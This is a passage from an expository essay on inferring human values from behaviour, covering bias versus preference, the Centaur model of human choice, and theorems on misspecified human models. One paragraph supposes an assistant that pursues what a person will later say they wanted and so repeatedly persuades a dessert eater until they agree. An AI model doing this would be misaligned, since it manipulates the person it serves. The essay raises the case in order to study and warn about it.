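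The critic listed these difficulties but ended the poker discussion by calling this the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about.

### Asking people about their mistakes

People often say they regret what they did. Such statements are also behaviour, but they may be useful because they are a different kind of behaviour. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Martin reasoned that a person's preferences stay the same in both cases while many biases don't, so whatever changes between the two must be bias. For example, people discount the future more heavily when they act than when they say what they want.

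Suppose that on the morning after, the dessert eater approves of having dessert on 34 occasions in 100. If the Boltzmann rule also governs approval, this corresponds to a score of −0.65. Let b stand for anything that distorts the approval, such as guilt. The observer now has two equations:

v + t = 0.85

v + b = −0.65

Subtracting one from the other gives t − b = 1.5, so at least one of the two answers must be biased. A record of dinners alone could not show this. But two answers are not enough to determine three unknowns. If the morning judgement is unbiased, the guilt b is 0, the temptation t is 1.5 and the person would rather skip dessert. If the evening choice is unbiased, t is 0, b is −1.5 and they like dessert as much as they seem to.

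Each further source, such as the advice the person gives to friends, adds one equation but also one new unknown, its bias, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. One correct assumption about one source is therefore enough. For example, an observer who correctly assumes that the mornings are unbiased can calculate the bias in every other source. Martin expected that an AI would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps much less than with one source, and regarded the size of the reduction as an empirical question.

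The method also works only if the person's values stay the same between dinner and breakfast. If the person really does want different things at different times, the subtraction would lead the AI to report a bias that doesn't exist.

Armstrong hoped that neuroscience could at least establish that people are being truthful when they call anchoring a bias. That would rule out lying, but a person can sincerely feel guilty about something harmless. The text that language models learn from already contains plenty of sincere reports.

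### Vicious circle or ordinary science?

Scientists often improve a theory and the measurements that support it at the same time. Early thermometer makers had no better thermometer to check theirs against. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between, so at least one of the liquids must expand unevenly, which people could then investigate. Similarly, an AI might start with a rough model of people, use it to interpret their behaviour, and use that interpretation to improve the model.

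This works only if a mistake in the model sometimes causes a disagreement, and with only the record of dinners, it never does. An observer that starts with a temptation of 0 infers a value of 0.85, then uses that value to re-estimate the temptation and gets 0 again. If it starts with 1.5, it infers −0.65 and gets back 1.5. The same happens from every other starting point. The hierarchical models of the previous section also learn about the population and the individual from the same data, but they avoid this problem because chance and real differences between people affect the spread of the results in different ways.

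Shah and colleagues in effect ran this experiment. In one variant of their method, the system alternated between improving the planner with the rewards fixed and improving the rewards with the planner fixed. When the planner started out as an imitation of an optimal agent, the final rewards earned 85.0 per cent of what was possible. With the same walkers and procedure but without that starting point, they earned −3.9 per cent, which is worse than standing still on an empty square.

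The starting assumption didn't have to be accurate, though. Only one of the twelve walkers was optimal. A system that assumed optimality and never revised the assumption earned 67.0 per cent, while one that started with the same assumption but then revised the planner and rewards together earned 86.4. So the critic was right that a system has to start with some assumption, but Armstrong had some reason to think the task could still be manageable, because data can correct much of a crude assumption that is roughly right.

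The researchers had written down these walkers' true rewards, so the corrections had a right answer to approach. For the dessert eater, further evidence can establish that evenings and mornings disagree by 1.5 and explain why in detail, but it can't determine which of them the assistant should go by. One way to decide, based on the critic's pseudo-definition, is to ask what the person would conclude with more time and information. An assistant could start by telling them about the gap. They might decide that the mornings are right, or that they have been too hard on themselves, and either decision would change the answers they give at breakfast from then on.

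## Do models trained on human text and choices already contain the typical person?

An assistant that talks to the dessert eater about their choices will probably run on a language model. Developers train such models on text that includes diet diaries, advice columns, restaurant reviews and psychology papers, so before meeting any user, a model can already explain that families don't eat their cats and that people who order dessert sometimes regret it. The robot cook that Sarma and Hay imagined in 2016 would no longer need to be taught that pets aren't food. Ordinary training now supplies a rough prior over typical values. It is less clear whether it also supplies an accurate model of how people choose, or a standard for telling their preferences from their mistakes.

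### Ten million choices

Psychology experiments record people's choices more directly than most writing does. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 trained further on data from such experiments. The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, and each transcript contains the instructions and what a participant saw and did throughout a session. The collection, called Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, in about five days on a single chip.

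The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another offered three options where similar tasks in the training data had two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately excluded from training. The table shows the probability that each model gave to what participants did, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

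| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The specialised models are psychologists' theories of particular tasks, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur had the participant's earlier choices in its input and could adjust to them. That ability is useful for value learning because it lets Centaur serve as a population prior over policies that narrows to one person as the session goes on.

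Centaur also represents more than an average person. In the spaceship task, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player picks an alien who may have treasure. Suppose a rocket flies to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who acts from habit picks the same rocket again, while a player who plans ahead switches, because the other rocket is more likely to return to that planet. Some people rely on habit, some plan, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its games showed the same variety. Centaur also reproduced a human limitation. In a study where participants predicted the moves of either people or a computer program, Centaur, like the participants, did well with people (64 per cent correct) and badly with the program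 (35 per cent).

But Centaur was trained only to predict participants' responses, so its training didn't require it to distinguish liking dessert from being tempted by it.

### Behaviour without cognition

Several cognitive scientists objected to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Theories of the mind propose mechanisms that rule out some findings. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to reproduce data like that too, so its success with real data is weak evidence of how minds work. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) similarly argues that when a model and a person make the same economic decision, that alone doesn't show that the same mechanism produced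 both choices.

The missing mechanism may not matter much for predicting what people will do. It matters more for deciding which of their actions are mistakes, because that requires separating the parts of the model that represent errors from the parts that don't. A psychologist's model of the rocket task has one number for how much a player plans and another for how strongly the player repeats earlier choices, so someone could decide to count the repetition as the error. Centaur has billions of numbers, and nobody has worked out which of them represent a habit like this.

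Binz and colleagues used Centaur to build a model of choice whose parts a person can read. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The researchers asked a reasoning model to describe the participants' strategy, and it suggested that people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. In the cases that only Centaur predicted correctly, the researchers found people siding with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that combines the number of favourable ratings with the quality of the experts fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. Someone still has to decide whether siding with the better expert is good judgement or a mistake.

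*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the complaint about mechanisms with a score for cognitive plausibility from 0 to 1. Half the weight goes to whether a system uses the mechanisms that theories of the task propose, a quarter to the range of its abilities, and a quarter to how closely its performance matches people's. Centaur gets 0.17 for mechanisms, 0.37 for range and 0.96 for performance, or 0.42 overall. The gap between mechanisms and performance is more informative than the total, which depends a good deal on what the model is for. Equal weights would raise the total to 0.50, and Centaur loses marks for being unable to see or move, which hardly matters for predicting choices.

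Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur on the rocket task without its special training. They gave five models written information about the task's rewards and compared their predictions with 300 human decisions. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, gave people's actual choices a probability of about 58 per cent, close to Centaur's 60. But when they withheld the outcome of the current round, the figure fell to 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. So the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models have already learned how people play.

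### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

Centaur's size matters little for predicting new people in familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. A model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their own reproduction of Centaur, provided they trained enough extra parameters. Training on human choices improved predictions roughly ten times as much as increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did.

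Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. In the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared closely, the probability given to people's responses was 58 to 60 per cent on familiar experiments and 36 to 45 per cent on unfamiliar ones, where the largest models did best. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with no training on choices reached 42 per cent on the unfamiliar experiments, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat it. Much of what the smaller models had learned was evidently how people behave in the 160 experiments in Psych-101, and few of the decisions an assistant faces in someone's home will resemble those experiments.

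Oh and Gobet also tested whether such models ignore the task and merely continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. They replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", but left the earlier choices in place. Across 27 experiments, this made the predictions worse than guessing. Removing only the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by 16 per cent. The models therefore use the details of the task. Oh and Gobet still don't regard them as theories of the mind, but recommend using them to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a theory has left to explain.

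### Do the models allow for human error?

Language models can also predict people without special training, but in one study GPT-4o predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions with what people had picked in 9,831 choices between gambles. Someone offered either $5 for certain or an even chance of $12 would maximise expected value by taking the gamble, which is worth $6 on average, but plenty of people would prefer the $5. When GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of maximising expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational and closer to what people do.

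When the same models were asked to infer preferences from choices, their inferences were similar to people's. Liu and colleagues gave them the 47 choices of sweets and electric shocks that Jern and colleagues had asked students to rank. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the students' at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of how others behave more closely than they match people's actual behavior.

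That sounds close to what Armstrong asked for, a model of how humans interpret each other. But the choosers on the cards make no mistakes, so the test can't show whether a model and a person would classify the same choices as mistakes. Liu and colleagues also had no human predictions for the gambles to compare with GPT-4o's, so we don't know whether people overestimate each other's rationality as much as GPT-4o did in 2024.

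Newer models play as if people are not perfectly rational, at least in one game. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and know that the others do too, they all pick 0. Twenty-one of the models changed their guesses depending on the opponents, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. A guess of 20 is right if the average is 30, and people's most common guesses lie between about 22 and 33, so these models predicted human play rather well. However, Kim ran no games with people. The game is also a textbook example, so the models may have repeated published results without working out what people would do.

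A model's own mistakes are a poor guide to what people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked 21 models to estimate how hard test questions are for people. Their estimates matched human difficulty poorly, and the questions they got wrong themselves matched it even less. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, in choices between goods and gambles, reasoning models follow the axioms of rational choice more consistently than other models but still depart from human behaviour. For example, people usually want more for something they own than they would pay to get it, while the models show the reverse. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that larger models give more human answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. An AI that used its own answers to predict people's would therefore make different errors on different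 kinds of questions.

Part of the trouble may come from turning a language model into an assistant. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and reason correctly, which is called post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of many open models on Psych-201, a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But in the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

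The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. If so, the version of a model that people talk to is usually not the best one for predicting human behavior. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Training Centaur on human choices improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks that were new to it.

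### Whose choices and whose values?

Centaur's creators acknowledge that its training data, Psych-101, has a strong bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Psych-201 adds several cross-cultural studies and a wider range of ages. Models trained on text also have a political slant. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites research in which language models reportedly favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. Millions of voters in each country prefer somebody else, so an assistant that treated the model's answers as typical would start out wrong about them.

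Giving a model facts about a person barely changed its predictions of that person's behaviour when Binz and colleagues tried it. Where they had the information, they added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results to the Psych-201 transcripts, and the effects were between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Such facts may do little to predict how a person behaves in a laboratory, just as nationality did little to predict people's values in Hanel and colleagues' survey. But the result was the same in experiments on development, where researchers know that age makes a difference, so the models seem to make poor use of the information. Although the test combined all the facts about a person and didn't isolate nationality, it gives little reason to hope that naming a country will correct a model's predictions about the typical person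 there.

### Pointing at "want" and "mistake"

People write constantly about what they want, what they regret and what they did by mistake. A model that predicts such writing well must have learned a good deal about how people use those words, even without an explicit standard of error. One proposal is therefore to have the AI use the concepts it has already learned instead of defining them for it. It would pursue what a person wants, in the ordinary sense of "want", and discount what people ordinarily call mistakes. Researchers might specify these concepts with a plain instruction or labelled examples, or they might find the part of the network that represents a concept and build the AI's goal from it. Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few labelled biases are enough, is close to this proposal.

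The proposal is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because choosing to use the human concept of a mistake is itself a normative assumption. It is attractive because this one assumption could replace thousands of others. Anyone writing out when people count drunkenness as irrational would have to add an exception for social phobia, and then exceptions to that exception. A model that has learned the concept has presumably learned many of these exceptions too.

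The proposal would also ease the bootstrapping problem, because a model can learn to predict text without any assumption about values. Trusting the concepts it learns still requires one. In the dessert case, the AI would judge the evenings and mornings roughly as a sensible friend would. It might ask whether the person feels relieved or deprived when there is no dessert in the house.

A model that faithfully copies a human concept also copies people's disagreements about it. The people who judged Evans and colleagues' lunch stories were almost evenly split over whether one diner preferred the café or the doughnut shop. A model that had learned the concept perfectly would reproduce that split, but an assistant booking lunch would still have to pick one.

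Experts also disagree about the strength of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih used three research reviews, which estimate that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. If researchers can't agree on whether the tendency is strong or barely exists, their papers won't give a model a settled estimate of how much to correct for it.

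A model may also fail to use a concept it can describe. GPT-4o could surely have explained in 2024 why people turn down good gambles, since the research is famous, but its predictions for Liu and colleagues mostly did not reflect that research. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, another 2024 model, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That is no evidence that people like Tenits better, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas, yet both models favoured Tenits when choosing for themselves. In another experiment, the models read scientific abstracts about loss aversion. They showed more loss aversion after reading abstracts that reported more of it, even when the text described it as a bias.

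Taken at face value, these results show that the models treated a mere choice as a preference and a labelled mistake as an example to follow. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The prompt about currencies included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests that people like one of them better. The prompt about loss aversion included an instruction to answer using only the information provided.

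*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title through a more systematic test. Its stories vary what a character believes, which fruits the character likes and what each action costs. The researchers compare GPT-4o's predictions across the combinations with a model of how people combine beliefs, desires and costs. This is a better test of a concept than a few separate stories, because a language model could get those right by recalling similar ones. Researchers could test a model's concept of "mistake" the same way, by varying whether a person knew the facts, felt tempted and later regretted the choice.

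Passing would show only that a model's answers follow the human concept, but the proposal needs the AI's actions to follow it. "What the person wants" and "what the person will later say they wanted" agree in most ordinary examples, so labelled examples may not show which one an AI has learned. The two can differ once the AI can influence what people say. An assistant that had learned the second could tell the dessert eater every morning that dessert is nothing to regret, until the eater agreed.

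## How wrong can the model of people be before the inferred values are wrong?

Every model of people is somewhat false, but some errors do no harm. The dessert eater's record fixes v + t at 0.85, where v is the value of dessert and t is the temptation, so any error in the assumed temptation causes an equal and opposite error in the inferred value. Suppose the assistant assumes a temptation of 1.5 when the truth is 1.4. It infers a value of −0.65 instead of −0.55 and rightly leaves dessert off the shopping list. If it assumes 0.8 when the truth is 0.9, it infers 0.05 instead of −0.05 and buys dessert for someone who would rather skip it. Both errors are 0.1, but the second changes the decision because the assumed and true temptations lie on opposite sides of 0.85, where the inferred value changes sign.

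### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a question about two planners. The person's real planner g turns the true reward function R* into behaviour. The observer assumes a planner f and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour, so that f(R′) = g(R*). They count R′ as good enough if it has the same best policies as R*, or, on a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that:

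- An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee, on either standard, if the assumption is at all wrong.
- An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality always finds the right best policies if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often in every situation. If the person's planner breaks either condition, the guarantee fails.
- The same observer always finds the right ranking of all policies only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different β.

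The condition on best actions explains the threshold of 0.85. Someone who values dessert at 0.35 and feels a temptation of 0.5 makes the better choice on most nights, so an observer who ignores temptation still infers the correct sign for the value of dessert. The same observer gets the sign wrong for the tempted eater, who makes the worse choice on most nights.

An error in β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred values. If the eater's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers 0.85 instead of 0.42 and buys dessert either way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far such a person falls short of what the observer would consider optimal. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as high when β is off by 20 per cent as when it is off by 10 per cent.

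This tolerance ends once the model includes anything else measured on the same scale. Suppose the temptation is 1.5 but β is 0.5, not 1. Then 0.5 × (v + 1.5) = 0.85, so v is 0.2, but an observer who assumed a β of 1 would have inferred −0.65. Adding temptation therefore makes the model more realistic, but it also makes it matter how randomly the person chooses.

### Small errors with large effects

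In these results an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is. To compare two reward functions, they remove from each whatever doesn't affect its ranking of policies, scale the rest to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

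They prove that if the planner is continuous, as the Boltzmann planner is, no limit below 1 can be guaranteed for this distance once behaviour may differ even slightly from the model's predictions. Someone who values dessert at 0.01 eats it on 50.25% of nights, and someone who values it at −0.01 eats it on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Such a reversal can matter even when a person seems not to care much, because someone who is very erratic about something important, such as taking medicine, can leave the same record as someone who is nearly indifferent.

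They also prove that the observer can't guarantee any distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the weight γ that a person gives to later rewards or in what the observer assumes about the consequences of actions. A small error in γ can matter because it is multiplied by the size of the later rewards. Suppose dessert gives a pleasure of 99.85 in the evening and a displeasure of 100 the next morning. With γ = 0.99, the two together are worth 99.85 − 99 = 0.85. An observer who knows the morning's displeasure but assumes γ = 0.98 needs an evening pleasure of only 98.85 to get the same total. If the observer later corrects γ without revising that figure, dessert seems to be worth 98.85 − 99 = −0.15.

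The theorem allows stakes of any size, including unrealistic ones like 100 for a dessert, but a population prior can limit them. If nobody loses more than 5 the morning after dessert, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the inferred pleasure by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is not excluded. So a prior over typical values can limit the errors caused by a faulty planner, as well as reduce the number of observations needed.

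In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative result. They prove that when actions lie on a continuous scale, an almost perfect model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they like low numbers or high ones. The person behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0 they favour one tiny interval by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick a number from it less than once in a thousand choices. But if the interval lies near 1 and the only recorded choice falls inside it, the observer concludes that someone who likes low numbers likes high ones.

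Hong and colleagues consider such people too contrived to worry about much. Their main theorem covers better-behaved cases:

E‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π′)]

θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ′ for the inferred ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed policy π′ predicts the person's real policy π* when both use the true parameters. The theorem assumes only one set of parameters fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn someone who prefers chocolate into someone who prefers vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule, but found that many natural biases satisfy it.

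The guarantee can be weak even when the assumptions hold. For a choice between two options, c is at most 0.25, so the squared error may be eight or more times the divergence. Hong and colleagues show that when people misjudge the consequences of their actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the misjudgement, but the constant of proportionality is 80,000 with four actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99. In their simulations, however, errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the divergence was small.

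Skalse and Abate object that there is usually no single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of error is misleading. For example, values of 0.05 and −0.05 differ by only 0.1 but lead to opposite shopping lists, while values of 1 and 5 lead to the same one. Both criticisms are fair, but the theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single bad case can defeat it. Hong and colleagues show what happens on average when behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

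The theorem is also hard to use, because nobody can calculate the divergence without knowing the person's true values. A model that leaves out temptation fits the dessert eater's record perfectly with v set to 0.85. Its error appears only when v is set to the true value of −0.65, and it predicts dessert on 34 nights in 100 instead of 70. The divergence is then 0.26, and the squared error in the inferred value is 2.25.

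### Predicting well with the wrong values

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans had warned about this gap between predicting actions and inferring values. Training rewards a model for predicting what it can observe, but nobody observes a person's values. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days. A model with the right goal could be right on all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person works and misses two days, selecting for accuracy will favor the first model.

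They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed near-rationality gave a very high probability that the person didn't care about the paper. When the person finally wrote it, the model's estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model attributed all the person's behavior to random noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

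One objection is that a richer record would show that the model is wrong, since people who study for an exam read differently from people who read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but note that language models based on grammatical structure had predicted text less well than cruder models that ignored it. They also expect most data to be brief snapshots of many people, which include plenty of studying but rarely its purpose. For example, the records behind Centaur's predictions cover experimental sessions rather than careers.

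Even a perfect fit to people's behaviour may be weak evidence that the model of people is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model can fit any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability, whether or not people choose as the model assumes.

An observer can infer the wrong values by misjudging what a person knew. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. The opposite mistake is to assume the person knew less than they did. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers experts such as doctors, who may have noticed things that the data leave out. Its method finds the smallest change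 to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, that is a reason to check the record before concluding that the doctor has odd priorities.

A hidden error may show only when circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) demonstrate this for AI agents with the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. They describe two models of how the treatments work that both fit everything an observer has seen, so either could be guiding the system. Suppose the patients then take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 1 patient in 5 and the second in 4 in 5. Under the other, the first succeeds in 4 in 5 and the second in 2 in 5, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

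### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that human error can also help an observer infer someone's values, if the observer knows what form the error takes. A perfectly rational person eats dessert every night whether they value it at 0.1 or at 5. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a person who values it at 0.1 eats it on about 52 nights in 100, and one who values it at 5 on about 99, so the observer can estimate how much they value dessert from how often they skip it. The paper also proves that in some decision problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of the possible reward functions they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals it completely.

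They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who had one of four possible reward functions. Identifying the right one takes ln 4, or 1.39, units of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, which revealed just 0.004 units. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged. This revealed 0.70 units, about enough to rule out half the possibilities. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

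But the benefit depends on modelling the irrationality correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The same can happen in the dessert example. Suppose an observer who doesn't know about the temptation of 1.5 starts with even odds between a value of 0.85 and the true value of −0.65. After seven desserts in ten nights, the odds are 14 to 1 in favour of 0.85. After 70 in 100, they are about 300 billion to 1.

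An inexact model can still be useful. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even using the wrong model of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person was better than ignoring short-sightedness. This suggests psychologists could help a good deal by establishing which kinds of mistakes people make in which situations, even before anyone can measure them precisely. But an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from biased people than from rational ones.

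### Feedback that depends less on the model

Another approach is to collect evidence that is easier to interpret. Milli's *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022) uses Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's economic theory of temptation, in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it, subject to temptation. Milli wants to learn what the person prefers when choosing the menu, before being tempted. She shows that a method that treats the person as rational and ignores temptation cannot recover these preferences.

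Choices between menus can reveal a person's temptations. Someone who feels no temptation never gains by having fewer options. If the dessert eater picks a restaurant that serves only fruit over an otherwise identical one that serves fruit and cake, they probably want to avoid being tempted by the cake. For n possible items, the number of menu comparisons Milli's method needs grows in proportion to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer. Twenty dishes can form over a million menus, but n² log n is only about 1,700, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor.

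The observer no longer needs to know the strength of the temptation in advance, but must assume that the person foresees it, as Beth did when she detoured around the doughnut shop. Treating the first-stage choice as the person's real preference is also a normative assumption, though many people would accept it.

Milli's work on Twitter depends on one rare but especially clear signal, which is a user selecting "don't show me this" on a post. That user almost certainly doesn't value the post. Likes, clicks, shares and replies are doubtful evidence that a user values a post, since people also click on things that annoy them. Milli's model uses the clear signal to learn how the others relate to value. If users often reply to posts they later reject, for example, the model can learn to give replies less weight. Milli applied the method to millions of users. Like the assumption that the dessert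 eater's mornings are unbiased, the assumption about this one signal affects how all the others are interpreted. If people sometimes hide posts they would be glad to have read, those interpretations could be wrong too.

A simpler model of people can be safer than a more elaborate one. People demonstrating a task may exaggerate to teach it. Milli proves that an observer who assumes a demonstrator is simply pursuing the reward is more robust than one who assumes the demonstrator is teaching, and experiments with human data supported this.

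### Tests with known answers

If a model can predict people well and still misread their values, researchers should judge it by the values it recovers. That means testing it on the behaviour of people whose values they know independently, and comparing the values it infers with the known ones. In the grid-world experiment by Shah and colleagues, the system that predicted behaviour best recovered almost nothing of what the walkers wanted, so a test of prediction and a test of recovered values can give opposite results.

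A good test should also have a planner act on the recovered values, because a planner tends to choose options whose value has been overestimated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes true utility as the model's estimate plus an error, and warns that a good fit to the original data guarantees little once a system optimises the estimate. Suppose an assistant picks the option it rates highest out of 100, and that the true values and the errors independently follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option will look 3.5 points better than average but will be only 1.8 points better.

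Simulated people are the easiest to test because researchers write their reward functions. In one test in *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, simulated people compared options almost at random (β = 0.01), while the model assumed they were nearly rational (β = 5). Simulations let researchers vary one bias at a time, but only biases that somebody has already put into equations.

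Researchers can run these tests with real people by giving them a goal. Hong and colleagues had 10 people play a game in which they land a spacecraft on a pad, and then tried to infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model of the players from expert play towards a policy that imitated them, the inferred position became more accurate. This is one of the few such tests with human mistakes, but the model had to become accurate eventually, because it ended as a copy of the policy it was meant to explain. The researchers also combined all 10 players into one policy, so the test didn't measure how accurate the model was for any particular player.

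Tests of people's own values are much rarer, because nobody knows the correct answers to check against. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for this reason. They considered asking people to report their reward functions, but such reports can be biased too, and a test based on wrong assumptions about those biases would favor models that made the same assumptions. Milli had the same difficulty on Twitter and assessed the model partly by whether its results matched a sensible idea of value. Experimenters also can't give each participant a single known bias, since people already have a mixture of biases.

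Assigned goals avoid this problem but leave out the cases that cause the most trouble. Nobody playing the landing game is tempted to miss the pad, so the game can't test whether a model would recognise temptation. As a compromise, researchers could use goals that people already have and that nobody disputes. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, from which a naive system might infer that the person enjoys resetting them. Researchers could give a model thousands of such records and check whether it infers that people want to get into their accounts.

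Researchers would also need to choose the test situations carefully. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is misleading in only a fraction of situations, where two possible reward functions differ. If that fraction is 1 in 100, a test on 50 randomly chosen situations has a 61 per cent chance of including none of them. To test a model of people, researchers would need to find situations in which people regularly do something other than what they want, and they can recognise these only where they already know what people want.

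## How well does a model of typical people serve one particular person?

A population prior can describe people in general very well and still be wrong about the person an assistant works for. A single accuracy score doesn't show when this happens. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they tried to measure how well people understand each other.

### Right about people, or right about this person

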